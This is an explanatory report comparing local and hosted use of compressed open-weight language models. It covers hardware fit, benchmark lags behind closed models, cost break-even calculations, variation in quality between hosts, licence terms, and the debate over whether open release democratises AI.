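Unsloth's "1-bit" versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next both solved more DeepSWE tasks than the uncompressed Qwen3.8-27B. This is the best evidence for choosing a heavily compressed large model for long agentic tasks. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 748 billion parameters, which would take up 140 GB even at 1.5 bits per weight, so it needs a machine with more than 128 GB of memory.

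Very small models are poor candidates for heavy compression. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Granite model at 3.15 bits scored close to zero on agent tasks with one agent program. With another it scored zero, because every run reached its time limit.

Large models have a clearer advantage in factual knowledge. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis gave the dense Qwen3.5 27B the same overall score as a 122-billion-parameter model from the same family, but found that models with fewer than 32 billion parameters recall facts less well and cannot make up for it by reasoning longer. Compression probably does not remove this advantage, since most of the larger models that Singh and colleagues tested lost little of their ability to define rare words at Q2_K. Someone who wants to look up facts offline has good reason to try the large model first.

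### A 32 GB graphics card

The best candidate for a 32 GB card is Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released on 4 December 2026. It scores 25 on the current version of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, according to 凤凰网's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). (This index uses a different scale from the one on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 341.) Qwen3.8-27B scores 20. Ling-3.2-air, with 124 billion parameters, scores 23 at full size and would have to be compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight to fit in 23 GB. That would lower its score further, so Qwen4-35B-A3B is the better choice on this measure.

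The new model is larger than its name suggests. Qwen lists about 57 billion stored parameters on the download page. According to TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B*, about 20 billion of these are in lookup tables and 2 billion help predict several tokens at once. At 4.5 bits per weight, all 57 billion take up 32 GB, which leaves no room for anything else on a 32 GB card. Without the tables, the model takes up about 21 GB. 凤凰网's headline figure of 18 GB probably leaves out the tables too. The model suits a 32 GB card if the software can keep the tables in system memory, as vLLM does for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

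Otherwise the safe choice is Qwen3.8-27B, whose 4-bit file takes 17 GB. The 23 GB budget fits a version with up to about 6.5 bits per weight. In Migdał's tests, the 4-bit file matched the 16-bit original on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so the extra bits are mostly a precaution for longer tasks. The new model leads on 10 of 12 tests in Alibaba's own results, but hardly anyone has had time to test compressed versions of it.

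### A 128 GB laptop or desktop

A 128 GB machine has room for a much larger model, but the small ones remain competitive. The table lists four candidates.

| Model | Parameters stored | Bits per weight | Size of weights | Intelligence Index, full-size model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 8.5 | 29 GB | 20 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 57 billion | 8.5 | 61 GB | 25 |
| Ling-3.2-air | 124 billion | 4.5 | 70 GB | 23 |
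| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 2.3 | 81 GB | 47 on an older version |

Artificial Analysis' older score for DeepSeek V4 Flash can be compared with that of a small model of the same age, though not with the other scores. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) gives V4 Flash 47 points and Qwen3.6-27B, which takes up 15 GB at 4 bits, 46 points. Artificial Analysis tested both at full precision. The article estimates that a dense model usually loses 1 to 3 points at 4 bits and that the V4 Flash file loses slightly more, which would be enough to reverse the order. Both models have since had successors or updates, so the April result is only a rough guide.

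The article also warns that the larger mixture-of-experts models become marginal on a laptop beyond 64,000 tokens. A typical DeepSWE task needs more than that, so V4 Flash is a doubtful choice for long agentic tasks at home, even if its answers are good. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next may be a better large candidate if its "1-bit" file fits. In Alibaba's results, however, the new Qwen4-35B-A3B scores higher than the full-size Flash-Next on 6 of 12 tests, including a newer version of DeepSWE.

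For agent work, then, a good starting point on a 128 GB machine is the same small model one would run on a 32 GB card. The extra memory allows 8-bit weights, longer contexts and several agents at once. The machine could also hold both a 4-bit Qwen3.8-27B and the larger V4 Flash, for someone who wants to use V4 Flash for factual questions.

### How fast small models improve

The best small model changes every few months. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that models that can run on a single top gaming graphics card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks.

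Newer figures show a similar lag. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, a hosted version of Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, released in February, scores 144.9. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score by April 2025, about ten months before Qwen's release. The Qwen score's margin of error is 141 to 151, so the lag could be several months shorter or longer. Local Model Watch's *Qwen 3.8-27Bは実用十分か？* (2026) reproduces a later comparison from a Hacker News user, in which Qwen3.8-27B scores 153 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scores 152. The two models were released just under nine months apart.

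The laptop article describes the same progress on fixed hardware. Apple's most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026, while the Intelligence Index score of the best open model it could run rose from 10 to 47. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a model that scores 20 is not twice as capable as one that scores 10.

The series also does not always show the best model available. It falls from 16 to 14 in March 2025, although the model that scored 16 still ran on the same laptop. Artificial Analysis changes the tests as models improve, so combining scores from different versions would make small models appear to get worse. Qwen3.6-27B has 46 points in the laptop article but 38 on a later version of the index, according to Qubrid, a cloud company. Qwen3.8-27B went from 52 in August to 20 in December.

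Osman (2026) predicted in *The Desktop Frontier*, a conference talk, that a single 32 GB card would offer the capability of GLM-5.2 by late 2027. Small models are ahead of that forecast, since Qwen3.8-27B came within one point of GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index in August 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*).

The two models are probably not that close. According to notes published with Osman's talk, Qwen3.6-27B beat a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on some coding tests but lost several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning. Local Model Watch reports that some users find Qwen3.8-27B gets stuck in loops of second-guessing itself, and one places it closer to Anthropic's small Haiku models than to its large ones. An engineer in the same discussion uses open models for scripts and system administration but finds them far behind on signal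 processing and chip design. These are individual impressions, but they fit Epoch's warning about benchmark tuning.

### The lag behind closed models

Epoch's 6-to-12-month lag applies to models that fit on a gaming card. Without that size limit, open models are closer to the best closed ones. Epoch found in May 2026 that they had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, since January. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch gives GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as an example of a similar gap in capability, and OpenAI took more than eight months to get from one to the other.

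Open models appear to lag further behind closed ones on tests that developers cannot prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* compared the two on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions are secret. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities, measured in October 2026.

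The gap is similar on long tasks. A commenter on the 17-benchmark comparison cites the evaluation group METR, which found in November 2025 that Kimi K2 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 58 minutes. That matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then about nine months old.

People who use both open and closed models for long tasks often notice a difference that benchmark scores do not show. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that open models are catching up faster with each generation. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 on their agentic tests after 4.8 months, whereas the comparable gap in the previous generation took 8.5 months to close. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5. They still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, and they attribute this mismatch with the scores partly to Anthropic's better tools around the model and partly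 to developers' ability to train for public benchmarks.

A lag in months measures how long ago a closed model reached the level that open models have now, not how far ahead the best closed model is today. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, which a closed model had reached only 3.4 months earlier, but by June the best closed model scored 60. If closed models start to improve faster, the lag can stay the same while the difference in ability grows.

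If a closed model could do a job nine months ago, a model that runs at home can probably do it now or soon will. That steady lag suits someone whose needs stay the same. Georgi Gerganov, the creator of llama.cpp, uses Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for what he calls "small mundane tasks", in a comment that Willison quotes. But someone who competes with users of the best closed models stays behind, because home users never have the newest abilities while the lag lasts. The measured lag also leaves out any loss from compression, because Epoch and Artificial Analysis mostly test models at full precision.

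The four-month lag also applies to models that few people can run at home. In April 2026, DeepSeek's smaller model, V4 Flash, fitted on a 128 GB laptop at 2.3 bits per weight. Its successor, V4.1 Flash, released five months later, would have to shrink to about 1.2 bits to fit on the same laptop. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) reports that Axel Labs ran it on a single RTX 4090 gaming card, but the computer also needed a large amount of ordinary memory.

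## Running the model on rented or shared hardware

A company that serves thousands of people from one cluster can charge each of them far less than the price of a suitable machine, because they share the cluster's cost. For one person, hosted access is usually cheaper than owning hardware for a large model, unless the hardware is in use for most of the day. The user gives up some privacy and control, and the hosted model may not perform quite like the one the developer released.

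### Why sharing lowers the cost per token

To write a token, the processor has to read all the weights that token needs. If 100 people are waiting for their next token, it can read the weights once and use them for all 100, which is called batching. A server with eight B300s can read the 140 GB of weights in a dense 70-billion-parameter model in about 2.2 milliseconds, whether it is writing the next token for one person or for 100.

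The saving stops once the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models the time for one pass, ignoring communication between accelerators, as the larger of two terms:

Time per pass = max(weight bytes ÷ memory bandwidth, operations per token × batch size ÷ operations per second)

Dividing this by the batch size gives the machine time per token, which falls as users join until the two terms are equal, then stays flat. After that, extra users only slow everyone down, so the host should send them to another machine. Memory also limits the batch size, because each request needs its own KV cache (*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, 2026). Mixture-of-experts models need especially large batches.

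Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured the effect by running Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits on a rented H100 accelerator that cost $6.98 an hour. Each request had 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens.

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Median wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
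| 100 | $0.31 | 2.6 seconds |

The same hardware is 24 times cheaper per token when it is busy. Even the first row, at one request per second, represents a fairly popular service with 86,400 requests a day. Someone who sent 200 such requests a day and kept the accelerator running all day would pay about $3,300 per million output tokens.

The contrast is just as large for Kimi K3. SGLang's developers reached 3,000 tokens per second per accelerator, which would cost them about $0.65 per million tokens if every accelerator cost $7 an hour. At the same hourly price, local0state's setup, which generated a total of 147 tokens per second on 16 older accelerators, would cost about $210 per million tokens.

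### What hosts charge

Hosts usually charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. They charge much less for input that is already in the KV cache from an earlier request. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot AI's own prices for Kimi K3 are $3 per million new input tokens, $0.30 per million cached input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

In late November 2026, OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hosts, listed 28 offers of Kimi K3 from 19 companies. Ten matched Moonshot AI's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The rest charged $0.15 to $4.50 for input and $9.50 to $22.50 for output, and speeds ranged from 22 to 150 tokens per second. Customers often pay much less than the listed input price because hosts charge less for cached tokens. At the offer with the most traffic, 91% of input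 tokens came from the cache, and customers paid an average of $0.14 per million tokens for input and $9.60 for output.

Some hosts charge less when customers can wait, probably because it lets them run more work at quiet times. Doubleword charges $3 per million input tokens for an immediate reply from Kimi K3, $2.15 for a delayed one and $1.50 if the customer will wait up to a day.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that hosts of open models differed less in price than in speed, context length and error handling. The data came from a service that routes requests between hosts and covered the last quarter of 2025. Choosing the cheapest suitable host cut the cost of one Qwen model by 38% compared with buying from its developer. Choosing for speed nearly doubled the throughput of a DeepSeek model. The study did not check whether the hosts' answers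 were equally good.

### When a machine pays for itself

The break-even time for buying a machine is:

Years to pay off = hardware price ÷ (hosted cost avoided per year − electricity cost per year)

A $22,299 Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, running nonstop at 20 tokens per second, would produce about 631 million tokens a year. At an illustrative hosted price of $3 per million tokens, that output would cost about $1,900, so the machine would take about 12 years to pay for itself before electricity. If it draws 200 watts at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds about $260 a year and extends the payback time to nearly 14 years.

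Real use involves a lot of reading as well as writing. The coding agent described earlier makes 40 calls and sends about 2 million prompt tokens, of which only about 100,000 are new. Suppose it writes 20,000 tokens. At Moonshot AI's prices for Kimi K3, the job costs $1.17, with $0.57 for cached input, $0.30 for new input and $0.30 for output. At the average prices customers paid for the busiest offer on OpenRouter, it costs about $0.48. A desktop that reads 100 tokens per second and writes 20 would take 33 minutes per job, so it could do 43 jobs a day running nonstop.

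| Work done by the desktop | Hosted price | Hosted cost avoided per year | Years to pay off, after electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing without pause | $3 per million tokens | $1,900 | 14 |
| Writing without pause | $15 per million tokens | $9,500 | 2.4 |
| 43 agent jobs a day | $1.17 per job | $18,400 | 1.2 |
| 43 agent jobs a day | $0.48 per job | $7,500 | 3.1 |
| 5 agent jobs a day | $1.17 per job | $2,100 | 11 |
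| 5 agent jobs a day | $0.48 per job | $870 | 26 |

Input tokens shorten the payback time because a hosted service charges for cached text on every call, while someone who owns the hardware can reread it for free. A desktop that runs agents day and night can therefore pay for itself in one to three years, but few people have the 43 jobs a day needed to keep it busy.

The table also overstates the case for the desktop, because all but its first row use prices for Kimi K3, a stronger model than any the machine can hold at 4 bits. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which would fit at about 4.5 bits, is a fairer comparison. It costs $0.26 per task from a host, according to an Artificial Analysis figure cited by the academic Thomas Hegghammer. The price of the desktop would buy about 86,000 such tasks, enough for 47 years at five a day. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ from the agent jobs in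 the table. The formula also leaves out repairs, which would raise the desktop's cost, and resale value, which would lower it.

Published estimates are often more favourable to ownership because they assume the machine is always busy. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of formula to nine open models. It estimates that $240,000 of hardware for Kimi K2 would pay for itself in 8.7 to 69.3 months, depending on which closed model it replaced, and that a $2,000 graphics card running a small model would do so in 0.3 to 3 months.

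They assumed the hardware would run at full output for about 160 hours a month and left out staff and maintenance. They also present the figures for small models as applying to companies that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month, but their calculation for one of those models, EXAONE 4.0 32B, assumes the card produces 127 million. At 10 million, its payback time against GPT-5 would rise from 2.3 months to about 28. They compare against closed models, but a buyer could also pay a host to run the same open model.

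AMD's *Agent Computers* makes a similar comparison for a small desktop with an AMD processor. It calculates that a machine processing 6 million tokens a day would break even around the sixth month, compared with paying for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. AMD sells the hardware, and a hosted copy of the open model the machine runs would probably cost less than Sonnet.

Local machines make most sense for steady background work. Tom's Hardware's *Ditching the cloud for local AI* describes a model that runs 24 hours a day on two mini PCs, with prompts of 7,000 to 18,000 tokens. For this work, it doesn't matter whether the model takes two seconds or two minutes to read a prompt. The writer's total use, including other projects on hosted models, is 50 to 100 million tokens on an average day.

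### Renting a whole server

Patil paid Microsoft's Azure cloud service $13.96 an hour for a machine with two H100s. At that rate, eight cost about $56 an hour, or $112,000 a year for eight hours a day over 250 working days and $489,000 a year if the server runs constantly. Long contracts and spare capacity can cut these costs by 30% to 70%. Erdil assumed $2 an hour per H100, or $16 for eight. Eight of these H100s have 768 GB of memory, enough for GLM-5.2 at 4 bits but not for the full-size Kimi K3, so a server for Kimi K3 would probably cost more.

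Renting the server for an hour at $56 costs as much as 48 of the agent jobs above at Moonshot AI's prices, or about 117 at the cheaper ones. Matching Moonshot AI's prices would therefore mean starting a job every 75 seconds, which one person can't do but a company running dozens of agents at once might. Even at 423 tokens per second, LMSYS's result and the fastest for a single user of Kimi K3, the rented server would cost about $37 per million output tokens, more than twice the hosted price.

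Patil reports a similar threshold for Mixtral, an older mixture-of-experts model, on two rented H100s. Below about 1.5 to 2 requests per second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would have been cheaper. Renting therefore mostly suits short projects, large batches of work, and users who need to choose the exact weights and software.

### Thomas Hegghammer's experience

*Are local LLMs worth it?* (Hegghammer, 2026) describes two years of trying to run models at home. Hegghammer, who studies jihadi propaganda, hoped to lower his costs, process sensitive material safely, and fine-tune models for special tasks. In 2024 he spent £1,500 on two used RTX 3090 graphics cards, which gave him 48 GB of graphics memory.

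He now calls the effort "a bit of a failure". The local models worked, but models in data centres were always far ahead, and the gap grew in late 2025, when tool use became important. His best local model is Qwen3.8-27B, which writes more than 50 tokens per second on the two cards. He considers it stronger than any ChatGPT model from before 2025 and thinks it could do perhaps 70% of the tasks he gives to agents.

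He can't always tell beforehand whether a task is in the 70%, so he hesitates to use the model for important work under time pressure. The model also takes about 30 seconds to start. He still uses it for simple jobs that involve a lot of text, such as checking his 3,000 note files for formatting errors and broken links.

For nearly everything else, he pays a European company, TensorX, for hosted open models, and he moves to one of OpenAI's best models only when those do poorly. He quotes $0.26 per task for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, against $7.63 for Claude Fable, which is about 30 times as much, though he puts the usual ratio at 10 to 20. Figures from Vercel, whose gateway passes requests from apps to many AI providers, suggest a smaller gap. In Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), open models processed 29% of the gateway's tokens in June for under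 4% of the spending, so the other models cost about ten times as much per token. By July, the ratio was closer to six.

Hegghammer estimates that a home system for models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 would cost £30,000 to £40,000. That is about the price of two 512 GB Mac Studios, which could hold GLM-5.3 at 8 bits or Kimi K3 at about 2.5 bits. It would not cover the hardware needed for the full-size Kimi K3.

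He therefore argues that society should focus on shared providers that protect privacy, because if private AI requires local hardware, only rich people will have it. He compares local models to solar panels, which cost less per unit of power in a large solar farm than on individual roofs. He also says that companies such as Apple, Nvidia and AMD have a commercial interest in promoting the dream of local models.

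His 70% is one user's estimate, and someone whose work is mostly short summaries might put it higher. The cost argument doesn't depend on it, because batching favours shared machines for any model. The privacy argument is harder to settle, since it depends on how much a user trusts the provider.

### What hosted access does not give

A hosted model stops working when the internet connection or the provider fails. In OpenRouter's figures for Kimi K3, most offers were available more than 99% of the time, but one was available only 77% of the time. A local model works without a network connection, as Hegghammer notes, which matters on ships, at remote sites and in secure buildings.

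Confidentiality depends on the provider keeping its promises. TensorX offers "zero data retention", meaning it does not store chats or train on them, and says it complies with European data protection law. Hegghammer trusts it with his tax records, emails and diary. However, the model processes the text on the provider's machines, and a customer can't directly check what happens there. A marketplace between the customer and the host adds another company that handles the text or information about it. The routing service in Li and colleagues' study logged token counts, timings and, for some requests, the type of task.

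The hardware's location can matter too. OpenRouter lists Kimi K3 as unavailable through its option to keep requests within the European Union. According to the browser maker Mozilla, 47 countries now restrict foreign processing for critical workloads.

A host can also change its software, compress the model or withdraw it, so only someone with a copy of the files can be sure of using the same version next year. Popular versions may still remain available for some time, since Li and colleagues found that older models often stay in use after newer ones appear.

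Hosted users also have to accept the host's terms. Databricks, a data and AI company, forbids customers from using the Kimi models or their output to build anything that competes with those models. Moonshot AI's licence for the downloadable weights contains no such ban, so people who run the same model at home don't face this restriction.

### Differences between hosts

Two hosts can offer the same model under the same name but give answers of different quality, sometimes because of an honest mistake. In August 2025, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored lower on Azure than elsewhere. According to Willison, Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting for how much the model should reason, so every request got the medium setting until Microsoft fixed it.

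After users reported odd benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI traced many of the cases to wrong sampling settings, which control how the software picks each token. It then found a large gap between its own service and an outside one on a public benchmark. It tested other hosts and found such differences were "widespread", according to *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, a post by its Kimi team.

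Moonshot AI has since published a set of tests called Kimi Vendor Verifier. The tests check that a host enforces the right settings, then measure image reading, competition mathematics with very long answers, and tool calls. The mathematics test is meant to catch damage from quantization that shorter benchmarks miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight accelerators each, which is more than most customers could afford. Moonshot AI competes with these hosts and gains if customers doubt them, but outsiders can repeat most of the tests.

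Artificial Analysis (2026) provides more independent evidence in its Endpoint Accuracy Index. It runs the official weights on its own servers at the developer's recommended precision, then compares each host's scores with the scores from that run. The index covers tool use, hard science questions and recall from long texts.

| Model | What the first results showed |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | The hosts with the tightest limits on answer length scored half the reference or less on science questions |
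| gpt-oss-120b | Some hosts scored 22% on tool use, against 37% for the reference |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Most hosts matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above it |

The largest losses came from length limits, tool-call handling and reduced reasoning, and the weakest hosts produced about half as many output tokens as the reference. Some heavily compressed models also never finish their reasoning, but here the host cuts the answer short. A customer may be able to avoid this cutoff by checking a host's output limit before signing up.

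Hosts also have a financial reason to quantize. Patil found that storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 raised an H100's peak output by 31% for a dense model and by about 70% for two mixture-of-experts models. Going from 16 bits to 8 usually does little harm, but a host could go lower without saying so. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes a range of possible behaviour, from ordinary software differences to undisclosed quantization to serving a different model under the requested name. In the worst case, a host recognizes test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. The paper also warns that undisclosed quantization may lower the average score only moderately while making very bad runs more common, so a single test could miss it.

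### Licences that bind hosts

Some open-weight licences also restrict who can sell access. Under Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, a company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI if the company and its affiliates have more than $20 million in combined revenue from all sources in any 12 months. A large cloud company therefore needs an agreement before it can sell any access to the model.

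The rule also covers derivative works, such as Unsloth's compressed files. It exempts internal use, products that only build the model into a specific feature, and services that only relay requests to other hosts. A separate rule requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Neither rule applies to someone who runs the model privately at home.

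According to *Kimi's Tightrope*, in the newsletter Interconnected, earlier Kimi licences already had a rule about displaying the name, but the requirement for hosts to make a deal with Moonshot AI is new. It argues that agreements with American companies will bring Moonshot much further within the reach of American law, so US authorities could put pressure on it in ways that wouldn't work against someone who had only published files.

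The licence's rule may help keep hosted prices up, since large hosts have to agree terms with a company that also sells the model. Willison noted that OpenRouter already had seven hosts for Kimi K3 when the weights appeared, most of them charging Moonshot AI's price. But Li and colleagues found that hosts' prices clustered around developers' own prices in 2025, before this licence existed, so the licence can't be the only reason. Some hosts of Kimi K3 now charge much less.

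### How much open-model use is hosted

None of these sources measures how open-model use divides between hosts and users' own machines. The best usage data come from gateways, which record only hosted requests. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reports that open models' share of tokens on the company's gateway rose from 11% in April 2026 to 29% in June and 36% in July, when they accounted for nearly 9% of spending. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, puts the share at 56% in August, up from 7% the previous December. Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August were open.

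These figures show that hosted use of open models has grown very fast, but not whether local use has grown too. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, from Mozilla's AI company, points out that OpenRouter's data leave out everything people run on their own computers, where small models are probably most common. Download counts don't measure local use either, because many people download a model, try it once and delete it.

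Hosting may be popular partly because open models take a lot of work to run. In a survey SlashData ran for Mozilla, 79% of developers who add AI features to software used open models, but only 51% of those had them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. Developers blamed the work of deploying, scaling and maintaining the models, and a host does most of that work. The production rate for open models stayed between 53% and 57% across company sizes, while the rate for closed models rose from 54% at small firms to 73% at the largest. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) found that nearly half of the engineers surveyed used open models, almost all of them alongside closed ones.

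The split between local and hosted use probably varies with the size of the model. A model with 8 or 27 billion parameters runs on hardware that many developers already own, so local use could be large. Very few people own a machine that can run Kimi K3, so nearly all of its use is probably hosted.

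## Judging the claim that open release democratises access

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model, and anyone with enough hardware can study and change it. Most individuals can still use the largest models only through a host, and nobody outside the developer gains a say in what it builds next. Whether this counts as democratisation depends on the definition, and people who argue about it often use different ones.

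### Four meanings of "democratise"

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes four ways AI companies use the word "democratise". The table applies each meaning to Kimi K3.

| Meaning | Question | What publishing Kimi K3's weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Can a wide range of people use the model? | Nineteen companies were selling access by late November 2026, but few people can run it themselves |
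| Development | Can outsiders study, adapt and help build models? | Anyone may modify the weights, but the training was Moonshot AI's own work |
| Profits | Who shares in the money that AI makes? | Other companies earn money by hosting the model |
| Governance | Who decides how AI is built, released and used? | Anyone with a copy decides how to use it, but Moonshot AI alone decides what to release |

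One kind of democratisation can happen without the others. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI drug-discovery tool that could also help design poisons. A few licensed researchers could use it under tight control and still make the resulting medicines available to everyone. The kinds can also conflict. If the public would vote to restrict a dangerous model, democratic governance would mean fewer people using it.

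People can help develop a model as well as download its finished weights. Over a year, more than a thousand volunteers built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Hugging Face coordinated the project and the French government funded it. By contrast, people who download Kimi K3 can only adapt what Moonshot AI has already made.

Seger and colleagues treat governance as the most important meaning of democratisation, because spreading a technology is democratic only if the people it affects would choose to spread it. They suggest that people who only mean "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility" instead. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar view and proposes levels for measuring how democratic a company's decisions are. Its early examples are Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, both of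 which brought members of the public into decisions about AI. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so a company can consult the public without releasing its models openly.

Researchers use the word "democratisation" as loosely as companies do. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers on language processing and machine learning that used the word, and found that 59% did not explain what was supposed to bring democratisation about and 75% gave no goal for it. The stated goals were mostly wider access and use.

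The claim that open release democratises access is therefore mainly about use and development. Costs and test results are direct evidence about both, but much weaker evidence about profits or governance, which are often what people are really arguing about.

### The argument that release spreads power

Mark Zuckerberg made the best-known case for open release in July 2024 in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay that accompanied the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. He argued that open models would bring the benefits of AI to more people and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also argued that organisations want to train models on their own data, keep that data private and avoid depending on a supplier that can change its model or its terms. He estimated that developers could run the new Llama themselves for about half the price of a closed model such as GPT-4o.

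The US government adopted much of this reasoning a year later. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that startups can use open models without depending on a closed provider, that businesses and governments can use them with data too sensitive to send to one, and that academics need weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The plan also calls for leading American open models because open models could become global standards.

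The launch of Kimi K3 is good evidence for the advocates. Moonshot AI presented the model as "open frontier intelligence", although it conceded in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that overall performance trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days after the launch, the company stopped taking new subscriptions because it was running out of computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. With a closed model, new customers would have had to wait for the developer to find more accelerators.

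Publishing the weights let other companies supply computing capacity for K3. *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, counts more than ten companies that sold access to K3 within about a month. It separates resellers, which pass requests on to Moonshot AI or another host and add no capacity, from companies that load the weights onto their own accelerators. Together AI, for example, runs K3 on its own machines in the United States, and DigitalOcean chose its own hardware and tuned the software itself.

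Some people oppose spreading power this way. Krywko quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI earns its money mainly from closed models, so Ball has a stake in the question, but so do advocates of open release. Meta does not depend on selling access to models, and Moonshot AI had more demand than it could serve.

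A better reply to the advocates is that release leaves the most important decisions with the developer. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-model company Stability AI, defended open release by warning against a "centralised, unelected entity" controlling such powerful technology. Seger and colleagues point out that he was justifying his own company's decision and did not discuss who should make such decisions. A developer can also change its release policy. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes how OpenAI abandoned its early commitment to openness and how the French company Mistral, which started as an open lab in 2023, kept its Mistral Large model closed in early 2024. Both have since published weights again, OpenAI with gpt-oss and Mistral with Large 4.

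A developer cannot take back weights that are already public, though. In 2023 Meta gave the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but it leaked to the public within a week. Anyone with a copy of Kimi K3 and the hardware to run it can keep using it whatever Moonshot AI decides next. Release therefore protects people from losing the models they already have, but it does not entitle them to later ones.

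Governments also value open models as a source of influence, which is a different aim from spreading power. The US plan aims to have the world build on models "founded on American values". Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) gives one British view of the plan in its title, but also describes a possible opportunity for countries such as the UK. *US cloud giants in talks to host China’s Kimi K3* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He says a Chinese model will enter the US market "as a rule-setter" if American clouds agree to host K3. Countries that build neither the models nor the chips gain a choice of supplier from this contest but little influence over it.

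### The argument that release favours cloud companies

The critics' best-known statement is *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024), by David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West. They accept that open models have advantages, since outsiders can examine, reuse and extend them. But they argue that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power in AI, because a few large companies still control the computing power, data and main software tools. Those companies can benefit from other people's open models, because everyone who uses one needs computing power to run it.

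The cost of running Kimi K3 fits this argument well. Hardly anyone can load the full-size model, so nearly everyone who uses it must pay a data centre owner. Even the US plan, which praises open models for helping startups and academics, describes the usual long-term contracts for large-scale computing as "far beyond the budgetary reach of most academics and many startups", according to MeriTalk, a government technology publication. The plan proposes trading computing power in spot and forward markets, like other commodities, but MeriTalk's sources said that no such market existed at the time.

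Cloud companies have found open models worth selling. 凤凰网's *Kimi也要“入关”了？* (2026) reports that IBM put two models derived from DeepSeek-R1 on its business platform in February 2025. In August 2026, IBM signed a $240 million agreement with Together AI, whose catalogue includes DeepSeek and Kimi models, to build computing clusters in IBM's cloud.

Moonshot AI wants the largest hosts, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, to pay it up to 30% of what they earn from services based on K3. At the end of August the talks were at an early stage, and the companies still had to agree on how to audit the number of tokens K3 had processed. Some smaller cloud companies had already signed similar deals.

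The licence that gives Moonshot AI this bargaining power affects big companies most, because its $20 million threshold counts all of a company's revenue. A startup that makes $19 million a year entirely from selling access to models needs no agreement, according to 虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026). SiliconFlow, which the article calls China's largest independent seller of tokens, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025.

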